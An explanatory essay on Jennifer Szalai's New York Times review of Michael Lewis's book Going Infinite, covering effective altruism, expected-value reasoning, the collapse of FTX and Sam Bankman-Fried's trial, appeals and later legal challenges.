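# Jennifer Szalai's New York Times review of Michael Lewis's Going Infinite

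## Bankman-Fried, effective altruism and Lewis's book

*Going Infinite* is a 2023 book by the American writer Michael Lewis about Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. A New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a month after the book came out. Jennifer Szalai reviewed it in The New York Times on 2 October 2023, the day before publication, under the headline "Even Michael Lewis Can't Make a Hero Out of Sam Bankman-Fried". She mainly criticised Lewis for believing Bankman-Fried too readily.

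Szalai has been the paper's nonfiction book critic since January 2018. For the four years before that, she was an editor at The New York Times Book Review, and earlier she edited reviews at Harper's Magazine.

Bankman-Fried said he made money to give it away, and he took his reasons from a movement called effective altruism. Readers need some of the movement's vocabulary to follow the book and the argument over it.

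### The ideas

Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. A donor who follows it compares charities by what each thousand dollars achieves, and may choose a charity that hands out anti-malaria nets abroad over the local theatre. Some members choose their careers the same way. Earning to give means taking a highly paid job in order to donate much of the income. For example, a graduate who could earn $50,000 a year at a charity might instead join a trading firm at $300,000 and give away half, which would pay the salaries of three charity workers.

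Expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A bet with an even chance of winning $300 or losing $100 has an expected value of 0.5 × $300 − 0.5 × $100 = $100, and someone who took it many times would gain about $100 per bet on average. That average is less reassuring when a single loss would leave him with nothing more to bet. Suppose someone can bet everything he owns on a one-in-ten chance of multiplying it by eleven. The expected value is 1.1 times his present fortune, but nine times in ten he ends up with nothing. A risk-neutral person would accept, because he judges a bet by its expected value alone, however likely ruin is.

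An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently destroying humanity's potential. Examples include an engineered virus that kills everyone and a permanent worldwide tyranny, even one that kills no one. Longtermism is the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority, and strong longtermism holds that it is the key priority. A longtermist might fund defences against engineered viruses ahead of treatment for people who are ill today, usually because of an expected value calculation. If the future could hold a trillion lives, then cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million would save a million lives in expectation. Nobody can measure either of the numbers this calculation depends on.

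### The rise and collapse of FTX

Bankman-Fried, the son of two Stanford law professors, graduated in physics from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2014 and went to work at Jane Street Capital, a firm that trades with its own money. He gave about half his salary there to charity. He left in September 2017 and worked briefly that autumn as director of development at the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's main organisations.

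In November 2017 Bankman-Fried and a colleague from the centre, Tara Mac Aulay, founded a trading firm, Alameda Research. The programmer Jaan Tallinn and the investor Luke Ding supplied early money. In its best-known early trade, in January 2018, Alameda bought bitcoin in the United States and sold it in Japan, where the price was higher, moving as much as $25 million a day. By 2021 Bankman-Fried owned about 90 per cent of the firm.

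FTX followed in the spring of 2019, run first from Hong Kong and from September 2021 out of the Bahamas. Alameda traded for its owners, whereas FTX was an exchange where customers deposited dollars or coins, which remained their property, and traded with one another. FTX became the world's second-largest cryptocurrency exchange, with celebrity endorsements and a Super Bowl advertisement, and Bankman-Fried testified before Congress on how to regulate the industry. Forbes at one point ranked him the 41st-richest American. By most estimates his fortune passed $20 billion at its peak, though most of it was in stakes in his own companies and related tokens.

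Bankman-Fried put $500 million into the AI company Anthropic and gave nearly $40 million to Democratic causes for the 2022 elections. In June 2022 he signed the Giving Pledge, a public promise by very rich people to give away most of their wealth. He said he wanted his money to reduce dangers including nuclear war, pandemics, artificial intelligence and threats to American democracy. He made grants of this kind mainly through the FTX Future Fund, whose team included William MacAskill, a Scottish philosopher and one of the founders of effective altruism. By its own figures, the fund had committed about $160 million to 110 nonprofits by 1 September 2022.

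FTX collapsed in less than two weeks. Early in November 2022 the news site CoinDesk reported that Alameda's holdings consisted largely of FTT, a token that its sister company FTX had created. The price of FTT depended on confidence in FTX, so Alameda's apparent wealth did too. Changpeng Zhao, head of the rival exchange Binance, then announced that Binance would sell its FTT. Customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, and FTX could not pay them. On 8 November Zhao announced a non-binding agreement to buy FTX, but Binance withdrew the next day, citing reports that FTX had mishandled customers' money.

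FTX, Alameda and more than 130 associated companies declared bankruptcy on 11 November. Bankman-Fried resigned the same day. His replacement, John J. Ray III, had led the recovery of assets for creditors of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. Ray told the bankruptcy court that he had never seen "such a complete failure of corporate controls". The Future Fund's whole team resigned together.

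Days later Bankman-Fried agreed, in messages to the Vox journalist Kelsey Piper, that his "ethics stuff" had been "mostly a front". He later said that he had meant corporate social responsibility and the like, and that his support for anti-malaria nets and pandemic prevention was real. Neither statement is strong evidence of what he believed, since he made the first just after his company failed and the second while defending his reputation.

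### The verdict, and where the case stands

Police in the Bahamas arrested Bankman-Fried on 12 December 2022, and he agreed to extradition. A court released him to his parents' home in California on a $250 million bond. After he gave a reporter the private writings of Caroline Ellison, Alameda's former chief executive, Judge Lewis Kaplan concluded in August 2023 that he had probably tampered with a witness and sent him to jail.

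The trial opened in Manhattan on 3 October 2023. Prosecutors traced two ways Alameda had obtained FTX customers' money. The first was a line of credit that let Alameda borrow almost without limit and without collateral, while many other traders on FTX could borrow from other users only if they posted collateral. Senior engineers testified that they had built this exemption on Bankman-Fried's instructions. The second was customer deposits. Before FTX had a bank account, customers deposited dollars by wiring them to Alameda, which was supposed to hold them for FTX. By the autumn of 2022, Alameda had taken about $8 billion of this money.

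Bankman-Fried testified that he had asked only for a safeguard against selling off Alameda's positions by mistake, and that he had learned what had become of the wired deposits only weeks before the collapse. Some of his former colleagues conceded that he might not have known exactly how the companies handled those deposits, but said nobody else had been in charge of both companies. Ellison and two other executives, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh, testified against him under plea deals.

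On 2 November 2023 the jury found Bankman-Fried guilty on all seven counts, two of wire fraud and five of conspiracy. Prosecutors then dropped a planned second trial on further charges, including bribery. On 28 March 2024 Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit $11.02 billion. *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction* (Neumeister, 2026) reports that the judge put the losses at about $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for lenders, which add up to almost exactly the sum forfeited. Kaplan also said Bankman-Fried had repeatedly committed perjury on the stand.

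Courts have rejected every challenge they have decided since then. Bankman-Fried wrote his own motion for a new trial, claiming new evidence, and later tried to withdraw it, saying Kaplan would not judge it fairly. Bloomberg's *Sam Bankman-Fried’s Motion for New Trial Rejected by US Judge* (2026) reports that Kaplan refused both requests on 28 April 2026. In the main appeal, the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, upheld the conviction, sentence and forfeiture on 12 June 2026.

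His lawyers had argued on appeal that Kaplan wrongly excluded evidence that the investments were sound and would eventually have repaid everyone in full. According to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court* (2026), the judges held that this evidence would not have been a defence, because a person who obtains money by a material misstatement commits fraud whether or not he means the victim to lose money. On that reading, Bankman-Fried defrauded FTX's customers as soon as he moved their money to Alameda, "regardless of how strongly he believed he might later return the money".

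Bankman-Fried has also asked President Donald Trump for a pardon. The Straits Times' *Convicted FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried seeking Trump pardon* (2026) reports that the Justice Department's pardon office listed the request in June 2026. He lost the appeal the same week. Trump does not seem to have made a decision.

Bankman-Fried's remaining court challenge is a petition to the Supreme Court, filed on 10 September 2026. Law360's *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction* describes two questions in it: whether evidence of victims' losses belongs in this type of prosecution, and whether the forfeiture is an unconstitutional "crushing fine". On the first, the veteran Supreme Court lawyer Jeffrey Fisher argued to CNN that if, as the appeals court reasoned, guilt does not depend on whether anyone lost money, prosecutors should not have been free to suggest to the jury that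 people did. Slashdot's *Sam Bankman-Fried, Former Crypto Billionaire, Appeals His Conviction* (2026) quotes Fisher as adding that the victims in fact lost nothing.

That last claim is partly true. According to the bankruptcy estate's figures, reported in EconoTimes' *Bankman-Fried’s $11.02 Billion Forfeiture Stands Apart From FTX Payouts* (2026), customers with accepted claims have received, or were due to receive, 105 per cent of what FTX owed them. But the estate values each claim in dollars at the prices of 11 November 2022, when the market was low. Someone whose coins were worth $10,000 that day and $30,000 by the time of payment would get $10,500. Some claims are still in dispute, and a payout years later does not show that FTX had the money when customers asked for it.

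The government's reply to the petition was due on 16 November 2026. As of 23 October, the Court had not set a date to decide whether to take the case. Bankman-Fried, now 34, is in a federal prison at Lompoc, California, where he told The Economist in October that he was innocent and that FTX had fallen to "a run on the bank".

### How Lewis came to write the book

Lewis made his name with books about people who see something in a market that everyone else has missed, among them *Moneyball*, on baseball, and *The Big Short*, on the 2008 financial crisis. The hero of another, *Flash Boys*, was Brad Katsuyama, who runs the stock exchange IEX. Late in 2021 Katsuyama was thinking of selling a stake in IEX to FTX, and he asked Lewis, a friend, to find out as a favour what sort of man Bankman-Fried was. The deal depended in part on Lewis's opinion, and he came away from this first meeting with Bankman-Fried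 impressed.

Lewis then followed Bankman-Fried for most of a year, sure that he could write a book about him but undecided about its form. Apple paid $5 million for the screen rights before Lewis had started writing. The collapse of FTX in November 2022 surprised him, but he kept his access and continued to interview Bankman-Fried as the case against him developed. Few reporters have had such long and close access to someone a jury later convicted of fraud, and most of the dispute over the book is about how Lewis used that access.

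The 288-page book came out on 3 October 2023, the day the trial began. Lewis argues that FTX was arguably solvent until it collapsed and that, by his rough arithmetic, most of the money prosecutors called stolen was still there. The later repayments give his arithmetic some support, at least in 2022 dollars, but they don't support a claim that Bankman-Fried was innocent, given how the appeals court defines fraud. Lewis could not have known in 2023 how the repayments or the legal case would turn out.

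Szalai could not draw on the trial testimony either, because her review appeared before any witness had testified, a month before the verdict. She was judging Lewis on what a careful reporter could have noticed by the autumn of 2023, when the charges were public but most of the evidence for them had not yet been presented.

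## What the review says

Szalai opens her New York Times review by saying she senses that Lewis "felt unusually flummoxed by his material". She writes that his books usually have an unsung hero, such as a dedicated public servant or an investor who ignores the hype, and that he first saw Bankman-Fried as one. She cites the book's opening, where Lewis recalls leaving his first meeting with Bankman-Fried "totally sold" and urging a friend to go ahead with a deal. She grants that Lewis's exclamation marks show some awareness of how foolish this now looks, but complains that "zombie traces" of the hero story survive in a book published eleven months after FTX collapsed.

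Lewis has more or less confirmed this. He told Bernstein (2023), in *Michael Lewis ’82*, that he started writing only in January 2023, but that he could have written the first six chapters exactly as they stand if FTX had never failed. The opening is a little less naive than Szalai's quotation makes it look. Kommers, who defends the book on Substack, quotes the next line, in which Lewis realises that he "hadn’t even begun to answer" his friend's question about who this man was. Lewis therefore presents his first impression as a mistake, but Szalai argues that the later chapters don't do enough to correct it.

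Szalai writes that Lewis was in and out of the Bahamas in the months before the collapse, and so had "a front-row seat — from which he could apparently see nothing". She bases this line, the most quoted in her review, on Lewis's statement that as late as the end of October 2022 you could have ransacked the company's huts without "the faintest sense that anything was amiss". She replies that Bankman-Fried had given a revealing interview that April and that crypto prices had started to crash earlier in the year. This is the only place in the review where she tries to prove Lewis wrong on a matter of fact.

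She then criticizes how much Lewis leaves unchallenged. He gives Bankman-Fried ample space to explain the collapse and insist that he meant well. Former employees occasionally object, including one who says Bankman-Fried "let me go out and lie" for him. Szalai thinks a fly-on-the-wall account is fine for most subjects but not for a billionaire facing fraud charges. For example, she asks "To Mitch McConnell? To save democracy?" about Bankman-Fried's plan to give McConnell, then the Republican leader in the Senate, $15 million to $30 million to defeat "the Trumpier candidates" in Senate races.

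The plan made more sense than Szalai's question marks suggest. Lewis explained on Freakonomics Radio in December 2023 that McConnell distinguished Republicans who really thought the election was rigged from those who were only saying so. Bankman-Fried wanted the second kind to win primaries. Szalai also mentions, in brackets, Lewis's report that Trump might sit out the next election for $5 billion. By his own account, Lewis was skeptical of this idea and told Bankman-Fried it was insane, because Trump would take the money and still run for president.

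The book ends with a guard dog. Bankman-Fried's parents bought a German shepherd that would kill on a command given in German. They learned the commands, but their son did not. Lewis remarks that it would have been very like Bankman-Fried to be eaten by his own dog. Szalai wonders whether this is a metaphor or a joke, and whether the dog stands for the former employees about to testify. Lewis's later essay, *Sam Bankman-Fried, a personal verdict* (Lewis, 2024), suggests a simpler reading. Lewis describes him as "numb to risk", unable to feel danger himself and so unable to imagine how others feel about the danger he puts them in, and someone like that might well not bother to learn the commands.

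Szalai ends with a quote from Christina Rolle, the chief financial regulator in the Bahamas, who said you could see Bankman-Fried was playing you "like a board game". The quote is a good rebuke to Lewis, though Rolle said it to him and he printed it. The employees' complaints and Bankman-Fried's self-pitying private writings also come from the book. Lewis didn't hide the evidence against his subject, so the remaining charge is that he drew too little from it.

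### The sentences on effective altruism

The review mentions effective altruism in four short passages. In the first, Szalai writes that Bankman-Fried had long been "positioning himself" as unlike other people in crypto. She lists his veganism, the beanbag he slept on, and his reason for founding his companies, which was to make huge sums and donate them as an effective altruist. This is earning to give, though she doesn't use the term here. Since the list follows the word "positioning", it may describe the image he projected rather than what Szalai thinks his motives were.

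The same doubt applies to her remark that he was a vegan "because he cared about the earth". She quotes nothing from the book to support it, and it is probably wrong about his motive. Lewis told Daugherty (2024), in *‘Going Infinite’ by Michael Lewis ’82*, that Bankman-Fried had decided in high school that he was a utilitarian of the same type as Peter Singer, the Princeton philosopher, who also argues for veganism. Singer's argument is about the suffering of animals, which is the usual reason effective altruists give for avoiding meat. The two reasons can conflict, because someone who swaps beef for chicken lowers his emissions, but farmers will keep and kill far more animals to feed him.

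Szalai then turns to "infinity dollars", the sum Bankman-Fried told Lewis he needed to address existential risks, "like an apocalypse started by artificial intelligence". She doesn't explain why anyone would put such a risk ahead of, say, malaria. She uses the phrase to contrast his grand ambitions with his scruffy appearance, which she describes next.

Szalai writes that Bankman-Fried's video games, averted eyes and unkempt hair all became part of a brand, which his "supposed do-gooder intentions" burnished. The word "supposed" is her only open doubt about his sincerity, and she doesn't argue for it. Caroline Ellison later gave her point about the brand partial support, telling the jury that he considered his hair an important part of FTX's image. Lewis objects in his 2024 essay that old schoolmates found Bankman-Fried unchanged, and that noticing that people like your looks is different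 from inventing them. Lewis also told Daugherty that the people at the centre of FTX "really believed in effective altruism", although once they were giving away customers' money "it became something else". Sincere beliefs can still be good for a brand, so Bankman-Fried's intentions could have burnished his even if Szalai is wrong to doubt them.

Finally, Szalai writes that Bankman-Fried cares a lot about "humanity" but little about individual humans, and quotes him as saying, "I guess I should care the same amount about everyone". She presents this as another oddity, alongside his contempt for Shakespeare, but it is also close to a basic principle of effective altruism, that a stranger's welfare counts as much as a neighbour's. A person can accept that principle and still care a great deal about each individual. Szalai never writes that the doctrine makes people cold, though some readers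 may infer that she thinks so.

Szalai never uses the terms "earning to give", "expected value" or "longtermism". She doesn't mention William MacAskill or the Future Fund, and she leaves out Bankman-Fried's reasoning about risk, which the book reports and which later came up at his trial.

News Sniffer, a site that logs changes to news articles, lists seven versions of the review, and the fourth is a full text. The Indian newspaper Business Standard ran a shortened copy, Szalai's *Bankman-Fried*, on 15 October 2023. It omits the "humanity" passage and the mentions of Bankman-Fried's hair and video games, so "It all became part of the billionaire’s brand" directly follows the description of his grand ambitions. The brand, which in the full text is mostly his mannerisms, therefore seems to include his wish to save the world.

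### The interview with Matt Levine

Szalai's factual argument against Lewis depends on what Bankman-Fried told Matt Levine, a Bloomberg columnist, in April 2022. By her account, he came close to admitting that the crypto industry resembled a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays earlier investors with later investors' money. She calls the industry "the linchpin of the Bankman-Fried edifice". Business Standard cut that clause, which is a loss because it is her only stated link between crypto in general and FTX.

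On Bloomberg's podcast Odd Lots, Levine asked Bankman-Fried for an intuitive explanation of yield farming, in which traders earn a return by depositing coins with a software-run online service. Bloomberg's *Sam Bankman-Fried Described Yield Farming and Left Matt Levine Stunned* quotes him asking his hosts to imagine a box that does nothing. You put a coin in, you get an IOU, and you can take the coin out again. The makers of the box also issue a new token and hand some out every day to whoever has coins inside.

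The token should be worth almost nothing. In practice, Bankman-Fried said, people on Twitter decide it might be cool, and the whole supply is soon worth $20 million. If the box holds $100 million in deposits and gives away tokens worth $16 million a year, depositors earn 16 per cent. That return attracts trading firms, which raise the deposits to $200 million. Everyone else takes the $200 million as proof that the box is valuable and bids the supply up to $130 million. The tokens given away each year are now worth about $104 million, or 52 per cent of the deposits (he said 60), and another $300 million comes in.

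At that point the box holds $500 million and the return falls to about 21 per cent, unless the token rises again, which happens only if people are still impressed by the money coming in. The box doesn't have to do anything useful at any stage.

Levine told Bankman-Fried it sounded like "I'm in the Ponzi business and it's pretty good". Joe Weisenthal, one of the hosts, added that nothing in the story had any economic purpose. Bankman-Fried called this "a pretty reasonable response" and granted that the cynical picture had a "depressing amount of validity".

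Szalai gets the tone right, but she applies to the whole industry what Bankman-Fried said about yield farming, and "Ponzi" was Levine's word. In the longer transcript, Odd Lots' *Sam Bankman-Fried and Matt Levine on How to Make Money in Crypto*, Bankman-Fried says that many boxes do end badly but that the most popular ones, such as Uniswap and Aave, have a real product attached. He also compares the boxes to food-delivery start-ups that lose money on every order while investors keep paying. But he does treat farming as important, guessing that it earned traders perhaps $5 billion a year and that sophisticated firms (Alameda was one) might have made more from it than from trading.

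Levine, who was there, didn't take Bankman-Fried's answer as a sign of trouble at FTX. He explained in Odd Lots' *Matt Levine on the Collapse of Alameda and FTX*, recorded the week after the bankruptcy, that he had heard a clear-eyed man who ran an exchange and made money from trading regardless of what the coins were worth. FTX also competed, loosely, with the services Bankman-Fried was mocking. Levine saw the answer differently after seeing the balance sheet that Bankman-Fried sent to possible rescuers. Much of it consisted of FTT and Serum, two tokens from Bankman-Fried's own group, valued at prices nobody would have paid for all of them. "What happened at FTX was kind of what he described to us", Levine concluded. He began his column that week, *Matt Levine's Money Stuff* (Levine, 2022), under the heading "The box".

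Szalai leaves out the part of the interview that looks worst in hindsight. Bankman-Fried said that you could borrow dollars against the token, never pay them back, and let the lender keep the token. Alameda borrowed heavily in this way. Lewis writes in his 2024 essay that crypto lenders had lent it roughly $10 billion and accepted Bankman-Fried's tokens as collateral. But a listener in April 2022 could not have known that, because Alameda did not publish its accounts.

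The timing also weakens her argument. According to Lewis's essay, both sides at the trial agreed that Alameda held enough liquid assets to repay FTX's customers until mid-June 2022. So in April the customers' money was already in the wrong place, but Alameda could still have repaid it. The interview gave a reporter an excellent reason to ask what Alameda owned and how much of it was tokens that Bankman-Fried's companies had created, but it was weak evidence that something was wrong at FTX. Her point about the crypto crash is also about the market as a whole, though the crash led lenders to call in Alameda's loans.

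Lewis's own book contains better evidence against him. Asterisk's *Michael Lewis's Blind Side* cites its account of April 2018, when Alameda's whole management team and half its staff walked out, alarmed at Bankman-Fried's dishonesty and recklessness. FTX had no chief financial officer, and the company psychiatrist drew up the only chart of who reported to whom. Lewis knew about the walkout before FTX fell. He told Daugherty that he had tracked down the people who left, and that most of them had by then decided that Bankman-Fried was right and they were wrong. That helps explain why Lewis wasn't worried, but it doesn't make "the faintest sense" any easier to defend.

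### Lewis's replies, and the money

Some of Lewis's replies in October 2023 were dismissive and didn't answer Szalai's review. He told Bernstein that *Moneyball* had met the same hostility because baseball scouts were friends with the reviewers, and that this kind of noise is good for sales. DL News reported that he blamed Twitter at a London event.

Lewis gave a better reply in an interview that month, Hollywood Entertainment News' *Michael Lewis Doesn’t See What All the Fuss Is About*, where he said he meant to "leave a hole for the reader". On Freakonomics Radio, in an episode that quotes Szalai's front-row line, he said he had let his characters do the investigating. The main one is Constance Wang, FTX's chief operating officer, who repeatedly confronts Bankman-Fried after the collapse and decides he has no empathy. Lewis called the idea that he was blind to the wrongdoing "preposterous",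 since he could see what Bankman-Fried had done by the time he started writing.

That is a fair defence of the method, but Lewis doesn't follow it throughout. Publishers Weekly's *Going Infinite* (2023) quotes him on the nature of the crime: "Up close, it was hard not to have such doubts." He is sharing his own doubts there, so he is hardly leaving the judgment to the reader.

It is also a defence of what he wrote in 2023, whereas Szalai's line is about what he saw in 2022, and he has conceded a good deal about that. He told Daugherty that everybody was suspicious of the link between FTX and Alameda, but that they suspected Alameda had an unfair edge in trading, and it never occurred to him to ask where the customers' deposits were. He puts it more strongly in his essay: "No one guessed Sam’s crime before the market exposed it." This may well be true, but it is a much narrower claim than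 the one in the book, because a visitor could notice that something was amiss without guessing the crime.

In his other argument, Lewis added up the money that had come into Bankman-Fried's companies and the money that had gone out, and could not account for several billion dollars left over. He thought the bankruptcy team might still be finding that money. In May 2024 the team reported that it had between $14.5 billion and $16.3 billion against $8.7 billion in missing deposits, enough to pay creditors at least 118 cents on the dollar.

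How much of that money was there when FTX failed is a separate question, because some of the assets later rose in value. The price of Solana, a token that Alameda held in bulk, went from about $10 at the end of 2022 to $150 eighteen months later. FTX's stake in Anthropic, which John Ray had called worthless, turned out to be worth billions. The best evidence for Lewis is a conversation with Ray that he described to Daugherty. Lewis said that more than a year before March 2024, Ray told him he had already found $7.5 billion of the $8.5 billion owed to customers. If Lewis remembers this correctly, most of the money did exist early on. It still wasn't available to customers, and Lewis accepts that from late June 2022 FTX could not have repaid them all at once.

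The repayments hardly affect Szalai's review, because she never disputes Lewis's figures. The verdict is a bigger problem for Lewis. Bankman-Fried's defence was that he had been sloppy and had not meant to defraud anyone, and the book's portrait of him is compatible with that defence, according to a review from the UNC School of Government. Before the verdict, Molly White, who writes a newsletter on the crypto industry, predicted that a conviction would leave the book in "an awkward place". Lewis said after the verdict that he would have voted to convict too.

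Lewis doubts part of the testimony. Nishad Singh said in court that he was miserable and knew of wrongdoing in the months before the collapse, but Lewis, who interviewed him at length, remembers him as "giddy". Lewis thinks the plea deals encouraged witnesses to misremember their moods. The other possibility, which he can't rule out from memory alone, is that Singh was frightened during those months and Lewis didn't notice. That would be a clear example of what Szalai accuses him of.

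A later edition of the book has a new afterword on the trial and its aftermath, according to Apple Books' *Going Infinite*. Lewis's view had changed very little by the time of his August 2024 essay. He sees Bankman-Fried as a young man with an "intellectually defensible but socially unacceptable moral code" who made a huge mistake in trying to live by it, though he doesn't think Bankman-Fried is innocent. When an interviewer raised the criticisms again that October, Lewis answered, "It's all horseshit", which became the headline of Prospect's *Michael Lewis on his critics* (2024).

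### Other reviewers on credulity

Several critics reached Szalai's conclusion in the same week. In *‘Going Infinite’ review*, published in Fortune, Roberts (2023) wrote that Lewis "got played by his own protagonist". Smith (2023) complained instead, in the New Statesman's *How Michael Lewis fell for Sam Bankman-Fried*, that Lewis failed to see the limits of his subject's intelligence. These faults are separate, since a reporter can doubt a man's honesty and still overrate his mind. The New Yorker's critic was much kinder and, in a passage that the bookseller Abbey’s reprints, credits Lewis with showing that the settled story rested in places on unreliable information.

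The Asterisk review, published after the verdict, best explains how the credulity worked. The reviewer, a former Jane Street trader, agreed in early 2022 to join a crypto firm backed by Bankman-Fried, sent the firm a few dozen questions, and lost the job within hours. By the reviewer's account, people who asked awkward questions tended to leave or never got in, and those who stayed had strong financial reasons not to look. Lewis based his book on the people who stayed and liked to talk.

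The review also faults Lewis for reporting one of Bankman-Fried's estimates without asking how he arrived at it. In Alameda's early days, $4 million worth of a cryptocurrency called Ripple went missing, and Bankman-Fried put an "80 percent chance" on its turning up.

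## Earning to give and expected value in the book and at the trial

Bankman-Fried based much of his life on estimates like that one, and Lewis traces his career to a calculation he heard as a student. In the autumn of 2012, when Bankman-Fried was twenty, William MacAskill emailed him out of the blue. MacAskill was a 25-year-old Oxford academic recruiting students to effective altruism. John Lanchester retells MacAskill's argument in his review of *Going Infinite* for the London Review of Books.

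A student who becomes a doctor in a poor country will save lives, but another doctor would probably have taken the post and saved most of the same people, so he can take credit only for the extra lives he saves. If he becomes a banker and gives his pay away, he can take credit for nearly all of what he gives, because whoever would otherwise have had the job would have kept the money. *Sam Bankman-Fried and the effective altruism delusion* (McBain, 2023) compares a surgeon who performs ten life-saving operations a week, saving about 500 people a year, with a banker who pays for ten such surgeons and saves 5,000.

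The argument works only if nobody else would have paid the surgeons. It also assumes that the banker's job does no great harm in itself, which was not true of running FTX. But the basic sum is impressive even without exaggeration. The movement's usual estimate is that $3,000 to $5,000 saves a life, so someone who gave away $10 million over a career would save between 2,000 and 3,300 people. (Lanchester writes "tens of thousands", which would take at least $30 million.)

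Bankman-Fried told Lewis that the argument "sort of seemed obviously right to me". He went to Jane Street and, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *This Is Effective Altruism?* (2023), left because he thought he could earn more elsewhere, although his pay at Jane Street might have reached $75 million a year. People were trading about $1 billion of cryptocurrency a day, and he guessed that a good firm could make a million dollars a day from it. He cut this estimate by 90%, to about $30 million a year, and was still embarrassed to show it to anyone.

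Alameda made $30 million in 2018. According to Lanchester's summary of the book, investors took half, pay and severance took another $5 million, and after tax Bankman-Fried had $1.5 million left to donate. At $5,000 a life, that would save 300 people. He thought it wasn't enough and started FTX to make more. Morris writes in *“Earn to Give” and the Ethics of Mediocrity* that MacAskill had warned Bankman-Fried against betting heavily on his own ability to change the world directly, which, if true, means earning to give was supposed to be the cautious option.

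### Why he saw no reason for caution

Most people are right to refuse large bets with their savings. Someone who doubles $1 million can buy a bigger house, but someone who loses it may have nowhere to live. Each extra dollar matters less than the last, which economists call diminishing returns. A person with $1 million would therefore refuse to stake it on a coin flip that paid $2.2 million or nothing, even though the flip has an expected value of $1.1 million.

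A donor's position is different. If $5,000 saves a life, his first million saves 200 people and his second million saves another 200. The same coin flip gives him an even chance of saving 440 people or nobody, which averages 220, so a donor who cares only about the average should take it. McBain reports that Bankman-Fried argued this way in interviews and concluded that donors should gamble more aggressively than other people. He accepted that many would fail, and predicted on the Dwarkesh Podcast that people trying to help the world would be over-represented among "the most and maybe least successful".

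He also made the argument in a Twitter thread, which the US Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York quoted in *The Government's Sentencing Memorandum* (2024). He wrote that the world spends trillions of dollars on problems like disease and global warming, so there is "essentially no risk aversion on the scale of thousands or millions".

That seems right for a donor with millions, but Bankman-Fried had billions, and a donor has diminishing returns too if good projects can run out. In 2021 Ben Todd of 80,000 Hours, the movement's careers organisation, estimated that donors had committed about $46 billion to effective altruism worldwide. Bankman-Fried's fortune was a large part of that wealth. Losing it would close projects that had no other funder, while doubling it would mostly fund less promising ones. He half conceded this to the economist Tyler Cowen in January 2022, in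 the Conversations with Tyler episode *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism*. He said he could see good uses for billions a year, but the movement needed new ideas for spending money before it could use all it was going to have.

Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours interviewed Bankman-Fried the following month for an episode that presented him as a good example. After the collapse, Wiblin clarified his own views on diminishing returns and risk aversion and described weaknesses in how the episode had discussed them (80,000 Hours, 2022). The organisation also added a notice about its praise for Bankman-Fried: "To say the least, we no longer endorse that."

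### The bet Tyler Cowen offered him

Bankman-Fried had just agreed that he was a Benthamite, someone who follows the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham in judging actions by the total happiness they produce. Cowen asked whether a Benthamite should be risk-neutral about the welfare of society. "Yes, that I feel very strongly about," Bankman-Fried answered. Cowen then described a game with a 51 per cent chance of creating a second Earth and a 49 per cent chance that everything disappears, and asked whether he would play it and keep playing, double or nothing.

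One round has an expected value of 0.51 × 2 + 0.49 × 0 = 1.02 Earths, slightly more than the one at stake. Each further round multiplies the expected value by 1.02, so a risk-neutral player always has a reason to continue, even though a single loss would leave him with nothing.

| Rounds | Earths if he wins them all | Chance that anything survives | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 51% | 1.02 |
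| 5 | 32 | 3.5% | 1.10 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.12% | 1.22 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.00014% | 1.49 |

After ten rounds, the average number of Earths is higher than at the start only because about one player in 840 has 1,024 of them, while the rest have destroyed theirs.

Bankman-Fried first cautioned that the copy might not double the value, because if the two Earths were in the same universe, people from the first might have colonised the second anyway. He then agreed to set such doubts aside. Cowen asked whether repeated play wouldn't "St. Petersburg paradox you into nonexistence", a reference to an old puzzle about a game that has infinite expected value but that nobody would pay much to play. "Well, not necessarily," said Bankman-Fried. "Maybe you St. Petersburg paradox into an enormously valuable existence." He neither refused to play nor quite said that he would.

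His answer is consistent for any fixed number of rounds. But risk neutrality never gives the player a reason to stop, and a player who never stops is certain to lose everything, even though each decision looked like an improvement when he made it. Traders avoid this by staking only part of their money. With these odds and an even payout, someone using the Kelly formula, a standard rule for making money grow over many bets, would stake 2 per cent of their money each time. Cowen's game doesn't allow partial stakes, but the owner of a trading firm can use them.

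### Ellison on risk and rules

Caroline Ellison's testimony in October 2023 is better evidence of how Bankman-Fried ran a company than a podcast puzzle is, because she had watched him run one. In a passage that prosecutors later quoted, she said he would take a coin flip that might lose him $10 million if it might also win him slightly more. She said he had also talked about being "happy to flip a coin" that destroyed the world on tails, as long as heads made the world more than twice as good. It had to be more than twice as good because an even chance of a world exactly twice as good is worth no more, in expected value, than the world we already have. *Blast from the past, SBF edition* (2023), a post that month on Cowen's blog Marginal Revolution, noted the resemblance to the podcast puzzle.

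She then described a real bet, Bankman-Fried's 2021 plan for Alameda to put $3 billion into start-ups. According to Michigan Public's *She's the star witness against Sam Bankman-Fried. Her testimony was explosive* (2023), Ellison calculated that this could make it "almost impossible" for Alameda to repay its loans if the lenders recalled them all at once. He told her to go ahead. White reports that he generally advised her to borrow as much as she could on whatever terms she could get. Ellison testified that when lenders wanted their money back in 2022, she and Bankman-Fried took more money from FTX's customers to pay them.

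Bankman-Fried's attitude to risk largely explains why Alameda was so exposed, but not why he made the customers pay when the bet went wrong. Ellison's other testimony is more useful on that question. She said he was a utilitarian who believed that attempts to justify rules like "don't lie" and "don't steal" within utilitarianism "didn't work", and that the only rule that mattered was to do whatever would maximise utility.

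Many utilitarians do defend such rules. They argue that people who decide case by case whether to steal will make mistakes, usually in their own favour, so a flat rule has better results. Bankman-Fried accepted a similar argument about food, though if Ellison is right, he did not apply it to other people's money. He told Cowen that he had no objection in principle to eating animals that had lived happily, but that he followed a flat rule against meat because judging every meal was too much work. He had first spent six months deciding meal by meal, and had kept ending up with a steak and cheese sandwich.

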